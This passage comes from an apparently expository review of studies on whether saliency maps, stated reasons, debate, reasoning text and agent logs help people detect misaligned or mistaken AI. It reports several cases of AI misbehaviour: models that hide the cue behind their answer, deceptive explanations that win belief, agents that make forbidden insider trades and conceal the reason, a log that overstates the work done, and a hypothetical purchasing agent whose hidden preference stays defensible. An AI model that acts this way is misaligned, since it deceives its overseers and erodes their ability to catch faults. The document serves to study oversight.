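However, the evidence that people were consistently misled is weak. For two of the four agents, the most common wrong answer was only slightly ahead of the right one or within the range of chance variation. A chi-squared test on the published counts, treating answers as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so people's choices may not have depended on which agent they were looking at. In that case the maps were merely uninformative, as heatmaps often were with image classifiers.

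Saliency maps may be more useful alongside information about rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, both, or no explanation. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

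### Confidence

In the Pacman study, people also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table groups the top two levels as "confident" and the bottom two as "unconfident".

| Explanation | Share of answers that were confident | Correct when confident | Correct when neutral | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 49% | 38% |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 33% | 35% |
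| Next move | 55% | 28% | 29% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video. With the next move, people were confident in more than half of their answers, but those answers were barely more accurate than guessing. Only 21% of their very confident answers were right. With the reward forecast, accuracy was almost the same whether or not people were confident.

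Their ratings of the explanations were no more reliable. People said they understood the reward forecast least (3.0 out of 5) and the next move (3.5) almost as well as the video (3.6). Yet they recognized the lose-a-life agent about twice as often with the forecast as with the next move, which left them nearly unable to spot it. A developer choosing between those two based on user feedback would probably have picked the next move.

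### Explanation by purpose

The two explanations that helped both show where the agent's behaviour leads. They provide evidence for an explanation by purpose, such as "it's running at the ghosts in order to lose a life". This is the telic kind of explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude from mechanistic interpretability. Neither the video nor the reward forecast fits neatly among the four kinds. A video doesn't show what happened inside the network, compare the decision with an alternative, identify what would have changed it, or give a reason for it. The reward forecast does come from inside the network, but it describes expected results, not the steps that produced the decision.

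The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when such explanations make sense. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually much easier to treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the position on the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his account, people can predict a system this way without first looking inside it for beliefs and desires.

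Knowing an agent's purpose is useful because purposes tend to hold when circumstances change. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who intends to drive home. If the usual road is closed, the driver will take another one, so the intention predicts the outcome better than any fact about the route. Similarly, an overseer who knew that the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right could have predicted what it would do when the coin moved.

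But the intentional stance can also lead people to miss a wrong goal. Dennett's method is to work out which desires a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predict that it will act on them. With a misaligned system, this leads to the goal its designers intended. The people who studied the reversed drink-driving app seem to have made a similar mistake when they predicted what a sensible app would decide. To detect misalignment, an overseer has to infer the system's purpose from its behaviour and seriously consider purposes that no designer would have chosen.

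People find explanations that refer to an agent's purpose appealing, which adds to the risk. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people explain a car's behaviour in short animated traffic scenes, and 382 others rate the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the better people rated it. This predicted the ratings better than any other feature measured, including references to other road users or to the road layout and traffic laws. Whether the writers believed the car drove itself made no detectable difference.

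One of the top-rated explanations was that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". The same explanation would fit a car that had stopped at the crossing for a different reason. The study measured whether people liked the explanations and thought they helped them judge when to trust the car, not whether people could detect a car with the wrong goal.

### How much harder real oversight would be

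The Pacman participants had an important advantage over an overseer because their list of answers included "lose a life." Huber and colleagues also had participants choose from a list of game objects.

The participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey. It had no attention checks after the introductory questions, and several people said they were confused. Experts with more time might well do better, although neither participants who had studied or worked with AI nor those who knew the game well were more accurate than the rest.

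The agents also didn't hide their goals. These goals differed enough to produce different behaviour in ordinary play, so past footage was informative. Footage of the CoinRun agent in training wouldn't have revealed its goal, and neither would footage of an agent that behaved well whenever someone was recording it. Video therefore seems best suited to detecting goals that already cause odd behaviour.

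### Naming the uncertain part of a robot's goal

Some wrong goals differ from the intended one in only a single respect, which may be hard to see even in a good video. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether it helps to name the part of the goal that the robot is unsure about. Their robot learns from people who guide its arm through a task. It assumes that they choose a movement $\tau$ with probability

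$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from a laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If $\beta_i$ is near zero, the movement reveals almost nothing about $\theta_i$. The robot can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just busy keeping the cup upright. It therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks about those.

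Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. They knew that it should keep the mug upright and low, and stay away from people and electronics. The robot had learned too little about one of these aims. Before demonstrating the task again, participants either got no guidance, watched the robot try the task, or heard which aim it was uncertain about. The researchers made sure that the named aim was always the one the robot had learned too little about.

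After the new demonstrations, the robot's learned goal improved with the explanation (by 0.021 on a normalized scale of true reward) and got slightly worse without guidance (−0.018) or after people had watched the robot (−0.016). These differences were statistically significant, but they don't show that people gave better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, its learning algorithm weighted the new demonstrations as being mainly about that feature. When Merker and colleagues used this weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without it, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to have come from the weighting. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the demonstrations.

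The explanation did change what people paid attention to. Most people who saw it said they had emphasized the feature it named, while those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong feature. Watching behaviour worked better in the Pacman study, probably because those agents had entirely different goals, whereas this robot was weak on only one of its four aims. In the delivery robot experiment, people could also barely spot wrong priorities from the route and its totals.

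People who knew which feature was at fault didn't always know how to correct it. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as possible, so their corrections conflicted. Five of the 12 participants liked the explanation best, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

This kind of explanation also requires the robot to detect its own uncertainty, which it might not do in a case of goal misgeneralization. If every demonstration of CoinRun ended at a coin by the right-hand wall, distance from the coin and distance from the wall would both vary little. The method would probably treat both as well understood, so the robot wouldn't ask about either.

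## Do a model's stated reasons help people catch its errors?

An overseer who can't work out an agent's goal can still ask whether its decision was good. If a purchasing agent says it recommends a supplier because that supplier made the lowest offer, the overseer can compare the offers. This check works even if price had nothing to do with the agent's choice. The best argument for justificatory explanations is that they can be useful without being faithful to how the agent decided, as long as people can check the reasons against the facts.

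### Reasons that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI model says that 8,051 isn't prime and explains that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can check the multiplication in a minute, and it proves the answer regardless of how the model found the factors. If the model said instead that most odd numbers of that size aren't prime, that would be true but wouldn't help people verify the answer, because it applies equally to 8,053, which is prime.

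Such checks can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If the model had written 83 × 96 = 8,051, the overseer would know that the reason was wrong, but the answer would still be right. A wrong reason justifies a second look, but the overseer then has to do the task without help.

The same difference exists with text. A passage from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify the answer "Ulm". But if a model calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer was disappointed in the end.

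Fok sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with AI help outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. They also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. The results were already public when Fok sorted them, however, and may have influenced which explanations Fok judged verifiable.

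A reason must also be easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). A simulated AI predicted which of four exits led out of a maze, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

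In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, the path made them accept fewer wrong answers and raised their overall accuracy, so they hadn't merely become more suspicious. Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving the answer alone. When the path was blue from the wall onwards, people never accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

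Money mattered too. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In the simplest version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

$$p\,v > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, $v$ is the value of catching the mistake and $c$ is the cost of the check. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth 10 cents with the large bonus and 0.2 cents with the small one. If only one decision in a thousand is misaligned, even the large bonus makes a check worth just 0.05 cents. An overseer who gets the same pay either way will probably stop checking, unless checks are almost free or somebody makes a missed case costly to them.

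### Evidence without the argument

If the benefit comes from checking, people might do better with the evidence alone than with the evidence plus the AI's argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that they did in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

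Without help, raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. When they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, though only the first increase was significant. If a judgment that differs from the AI's verdict counts as flagging an error, $d'$ rises from about 0.85 to 1.18.

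Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The argument seems to have persuaded people in both cases. In a later round, after the raters had practice, the evidence no longer helped, and raters given the full explanation with a confidence score were less accurate than those given no help.

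Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe a similar problem in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a study of 136 people who answered questions about short texts. A good explanation of a wrong answer can lower people's performance by making the answer more convincing. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. The study's design partly explains this, because the AI was wrong half the time, which made distrust a good strategy.

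### Reasons for false answers

The danger is greatest when someone has written the reasons to defend a falsehood. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer.

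Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 had written. Half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning that the label was wrong and any reason defended it. These were the effects of deceptive feedback on belief in the headlines, in points on the five-point scale:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
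| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when a reason came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

So the reasons increased the harm done by the wrong label by a little over 40%. Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that people whose first rating was roughly right had much more room to move away from the truth than towards it.

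People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanations were logically invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant. The researchers counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand, one invalid explanation was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand. The result for false headlines fits the argument about verification, since people can spot a gap in the logic without knowing more facts. But a capable deceptive model can avoid invalid arguments.

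People's scores on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably related to how much deceptive feedback misled them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive reason.

The researchers mislabeled one of the paper's trivia items. They listed the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and classed the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, though flight recorders are bright orange. This doesn't affect the results above, which concern the headlines, but it does raise doubts about how carefully the team checked its facts.

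GPT-3 is also very weak by current standards. A later experiment with a stronger model, GPT-4o, comes close to a replication. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptics. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time, and the judge could question the adviser between rounds.

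Combining the published subgroups gives the share of correct judgments before and after the conversation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

If disagreeing with the adviser counts as a flag, the hit rate fell from 61% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 38% to 16%. The criterion rose from about 0 to 0.66, meaning the judges became far more willing to accept what the adviser said. Sensitivity ($d'$) rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, so they were hardly any better at telling when it was wrong, even though they could ask it questions. The researchers had told the adviser which side to take, so it wasn't misaligned in the usual sense, but the judges were in much the same position as an overseer whose only source is a model defending a particular answer.

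### The reasons that are missing

A justification can mislead without containing anything false. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short scenario. They also saw an AI model's judgment of whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable, along with its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw: an omission (a missing important premise or step), a contradiction between two steps, or a hallucination (an invented detail). Participants said whether there was a factual or logical error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

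| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | $d'$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at detecting contradictions and hallucinations, which they could point to in the text or compare with the picture, but they missed most omissions. Across the three kinds of flaw, participants who missed the error trusted the system about as much as those who had seen sound reasoning. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six AI models with no planted errors, and omissions were again the most common flaw. Some omitted steps may have been too obvious to need stating, so the low detection rate may overstate the problem a little.

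The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants flagged 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident phrases such as "without doubt". Trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses error detection, but these rates seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because they average 46%, while the flagging rates for the three kinds of flawed reasoning average 58%. A confident tone clearly made people flag fewer explanations, but it is less certain whether it also made them worse at distinguishing flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

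Omissions are especially relevant to misalignment because an agent that acts for a reason its overseer would reject can most easily justify the decision by mentioning only the acceptable reasons. The omission doesn't have to be deliberate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into smaller ones for people to help answer. Some questions were about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively. For these, the model produced subtasks about the content of the conversation, such as its gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. The method didn't improve accuracy on those questions.

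### Hearing the case against

One remedy is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the most encouraging early result with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but they couldn't. Software marked which quotations came from the story. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and also had access to quotations. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the COVID-19 claims, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in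 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran one on little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Experiment | Model arguing | Without AI arguments | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
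| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate did better in all three, but the newest result is weaker than it looks. The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but that group started well below the adviser group. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With groups of that size, chance could easily explain both the gap between their final scores and the gap between 57.6% and guessing.

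The judges in that experiment had a hard task because about half began with a false general belief (for example, that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed), and the judges read only three short arguments from each side. Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had verified quotations and had passed a selection test. These differences may explain much of the gap in results, and they again suggest that people benefit most from arguments they can check.

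People can't just hand the judging to another AI model. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the other models without implanted beliefs showed no clear gain.

An opposing case might help because it can state what a one-sided justification leaves out. Without one, readers have to notice the omission themselves, which Park and colleagues' participants usually failed to do. An opponent has an incentive to find and state the missing fact, and the judge then only has to assess the claim. If the purchasing agent mentions the low price and its critic mentions that the supplier missed its last four deliveries, the judge can look up both.

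This would also explain why, when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, an AI judge became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. In a debate, the side defending the correct answer also argues more persuasively.

Showing people justifications for two competing answers doesn't seem to be enough to help them catch a model's errors. Jain and colleagues gave raters one full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters did about as well as they did without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's own answer was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion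 even when the second was correct. Neither method included rebuttals to point out what each argument had left out.

Critiques of a single answer are a simpler version of the same idea. Jain and colleagues mention CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for writing critiques, which did better than individual people. People working with it did no better than the model alone, so it's unclear how much the human reader added. A critic model can also report faults that don't exist, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

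All these methods depend on the opponent having the missing fact and stating it. A critic given only the agent's justification may find a gap in the logic, but it can't report a delivery record it wasn't given.

### Defensible decisions

The questions in the debate experiments had right answers, and judges succeeded if they found them. Detecting misalignment is a different task because a misaligned decision may still be the right one. Fok limits the argument about verification to single decisions, not audits of how a system will behave elsewhere. Within that limit, the argument holds up fairly well: stated reasons help people catch errors when the reasons are easy to check and the check would expose the error. Such a check tests only whether the decision is defensible.

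Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to favour one supplier. When that supplier makes the lowest offer, the agent can give the same true justification as an agent that looks for the lowest price. Both CoinRun agents could likewise give the same justification on the training levels. When the supplier is more expensive, the agent can cite faster delivery or a longer warranty. If those claims are true and the overseer has no fixed priorities, each purchase may still be defensible by itself.

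Someone who read many of these justifications together might notice that the agent keeps choosing the same supplier for different reasons. That would be good grounds for suspicion, but the evidence would be the pattern of decisions, not the merits of any one reason. To find out whether the supplier's name affected the choice, the overseer would have to swap the names on two offers and run the agent again.

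## Can people find the fault in a model's reasoning text or an agent's log?

A finished justification gives reasons for a decision but doesn't show how the system reached it. Reasoning text and logs seem to show more of that process. A language model writes its reasoning text before it answers, and an agent's log lists the searches, clicks and purchases that led to the result, often with the agent's comments. If a purchasing agent favours one supplier, an overseer might be able to find the sentence or step where the preference took effect, but only if the preference appears in the record and the overseer recognizes it among everything else there.

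### Record of causes or justification?

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the first option was always correct. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the first option, but their reasoning text never mentioned this pattern. When the first option was wrong, they still produced detailed reasoning to support it (*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). Later reasoning models did somewhat better. When researchers slipped an answer into the prompt, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may differ.

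*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how a hint affects a model's answer and reasoning. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories whose authors, in most readers' opinion, had behaved badly. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% with a hint that the author wasn't in the wrong. At least one step of the reasoning text noticeably changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of the texts without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a text that mentioned the hint could be mostly after-the-fact justification.

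A model can also use its reasoning text as working notes, reading back earlier steps and building on them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking reasoning that had led to a right answer, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. On grade-school arithmetic, Gemma-2-9B silently ignored the corrupted step in 94.5% of cases and ended with a wrong answer in only 3.9%. When they did the same with numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. The model apparently relied on its text when it couldn't easily do without it. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that similarly concluded that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task.

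This should only partly reassure an overseer. An agent comparing twenty complicated offers probably needs to write the comparison down, so an error in it should be visible. But favouring a familiar supplier takes no calculation, so that preference could affect the choice without appearing in the text.

A model can also benefit from writing out its reasoning even when that reasoning is invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems for which software could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on examples with some of the words shuffled, were almost as accurate, although none of their reasoning passed the check. The study shows that a fault in the text is weak evidence of a fault in the answer, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

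The text can also lag behind the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which nine models settled on an answer internally with the point at which their text reached it. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept producing reasoning text after it had settled. An overseer who reads that text as deliberation will look for the cause of the decision in a passage written after it was made.

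Still, the reasoning text sometimes does reveal the real cause, as when DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 papers on using reasoning text to detect misbehaviour early. An agent's log can also reveal misbehaviour. For *When Agents Collude* (2026), an annotator read 700 logs of agents that had the opportunity to trade on inside information, and judged whether each agent made the forbidden trade and, where relevant, whether it hid the reason in its report and kept up the deception under questioning. No case seemed ambiguous, and every label matched an AI judge's. But the annotator was checking the AI judge and knew which trade to look for, so the result doesn't show how often an unprompted reader would have noticed the misbehaviour.

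Given these findings, an admission of a wrong aim in reasoning text is strong evidence of that aim, because a model with the right aim would rarely write one. Finding no admission is only weak evidence that the aim is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a wrong aim, that such a model mentions the aim in a quarter of its texts, and that other models never do. Reading one text without an admission lowers the probability of a wrong aim only from 10% to 7.7%.

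### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even if the relevant sentence is in the text, the overseer has to recognize it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence affected a later one. They defined this by removal. Let $q$ be the question, $T$ the reasoning text that comes before some sentence $s$, and $M(q, T)$ the sentence the model writes after them, which is $s$. An earlier sentence $c$ affects $s$ if

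$$s \not\approx M(q, T \setminus c)$$

where $T \setminus c$ is the text without $c$, and $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. There must be at least one sentence between $c$ and $s$, since a model that lost its last sentence would simply write it again. The models always chose the likeliest next word, so a difference couldn't come from random sampling. Another language model judged whether the two versions meant the same.

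One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asked for his weekly total. The model's reasoning began by restating these facts. Its seventh sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have changed that one:

- a remark that James is doing sprints
- the sentence that gave the number and length of the sprints
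- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- a sentence about understanding the components of the problem

The correct answer was the third option. Without that sentence, the model would have continued with a remark about what to find first, and participants were shown the beginning of that remark as a hint. The second option looks right because it contains the 60 metres, but the question also contains that figure, so the model could still write the same sentence without the second option.

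Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions about reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They got 29% right, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Technical education and experience with AI made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, the latter worse than guessing.

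This may not matter much for oversight, because many of the measured effects concern phrasing. Removing "let me break this down" changed the model's next sentence, but nothing suggests it would have changed the answer of 540 metres. In another example, removing "Okay, let's see" led the model to write a conclusion instead of "Wait, is that right?" Most people had picked the sentence that worked out a discounted price, which would have been a sensible answer if they had been asked what the total depended on. The problems were also easy grade-school arithmetic, from the same collection on which Jia and Mu found that a model ignored almost every corrupted step. People may therefore have had few substantial dependences to find.

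The removal test also misses a cause when another part of the text can take its place, as with the 60 metres, which appeared twice. So the study is good evidence that people can't predict how a model's wording depends on its earlier wording, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't identify the consideration that decided a purchase.

Du and colleagues avoided the phrasing problem by measuring each step's effect on the final answer:

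$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid q,\, s_{1:t}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid q,\, s_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including step $t$, and each step is a short passage instead of a sentence. They estimated each probability by having the model finish the reasoning 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, two passages raised the possibility of a mistake in very similar words. The first had no effect, but the second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

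Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of the steps written by the small model they studied most had a clear effect of more than 10 percentage points. They had AI models try to pick out these steps. The best model without special training did better than chance, but it scored only about a ninth of what the measurement noise would have allowed. Training helped a lot with texts that ended in a wrong answer but much less with texts that ended in a right one. That difference is discouraging for oversight, since the text behind a misaligned but defensible decision may not contain any obvious mistake. People might notice things that the AI readers missed, but Du and colleagues didn't test people.

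### Planted errors in six formats

Sometimes overseers only need to notice that a step is wrong. They can do this even with text that doesn't accurately show what caused the decision, as long as they can check its steps. But reading the text also makes people more willing to accept the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had 25 people in each condition, participants judged more answers to be correct when they saw reasoning text or an explanation written afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

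*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning affects how well people find errors in it. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logical problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They planted a single error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each of the 50 participants judged one problem in all six formats, with a mix of correct and flawed texts, and said which step was wrong, if any.

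| Format | Preferred overall | Sound texts wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several reasoning texts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

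Plans were the most popular format, but people located far more errors in plain step-by-step text and raised fewer false alarms. People could locate an error only in text they had flagged, so the last column gives a minimum for the hit rate. Sensitivity ($d'$) was therefore at least 3.1 for plain text, 2.1 for the series of smaller problems and 1.0 for plans.

These figures are imprecise. The false-alarm percentages fit about 2 in 26 judgments for plain text and 5 in 24 for the smaller problems, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between plain text and plans in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance. But the formats weren't all tested the same way, because only two had planted errors in the factual problems. People also saw the same problem six times, which must have made the later judgments easier.

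Participants' impressions of the formats only partly matched their results. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, 16 chose the series of smaller problems and 6 chose plain text, even though the smaller problems led to the most false alarms. Plain text was their most common choice for detecting errors, and it was in fact good for that. Plans may have produced poor results because a tidy plan draws attention to the approach, while the planted errors were in the details.

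### When the process looks reasonable

An agent's log is harder to check than a solved arithmetic problem, because the agent may have visited dozens of web pages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

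In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work with the existing display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three people noticed. In another task, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

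The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text described the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed whether the result met each of the user's requirements and listed the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

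People who accepted wrong answers often gave the process as their reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and another said that the agent's steps seemed logical. The process may well have been reasonable, but an agent can visit the right website, look for the right information and still read the wrong line of a table. A reasonable plan is about equally likely whether or not the agent makes such a mistake, so seeing the plan should barely change the probability that the answer is right. An outline of the process helps mainly when the plan is faulty. For instance, one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required.

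But people struggled when a summary left the process out altogether. For the third study, the researchers therefore combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7:

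| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People who caught an error did so faster with the new display ($g = -0.65$), but the 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so this could be chance. Across all answers, the time saved was smaller ($g = -0.29$). Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% ($g = 0.18$) because people accepted two more right answers with the new display, but they caught no additional errors.

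The new display did make people more confident when they missed a fault ($g = 0.85$, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so low confidence was a useful reason to take a second look. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the green ticks next to requirements caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

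The study was small, and participants could use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. All the faults in these studies, and in Lim and colleagues' experiment, were ordinary errors rather than signs of a misaligned aim. A misaligned aim would probably be harder to spot, because an agent that favours one supplier can search competently, meet every stated requirement and still pick that supplier from the acceptable offers.

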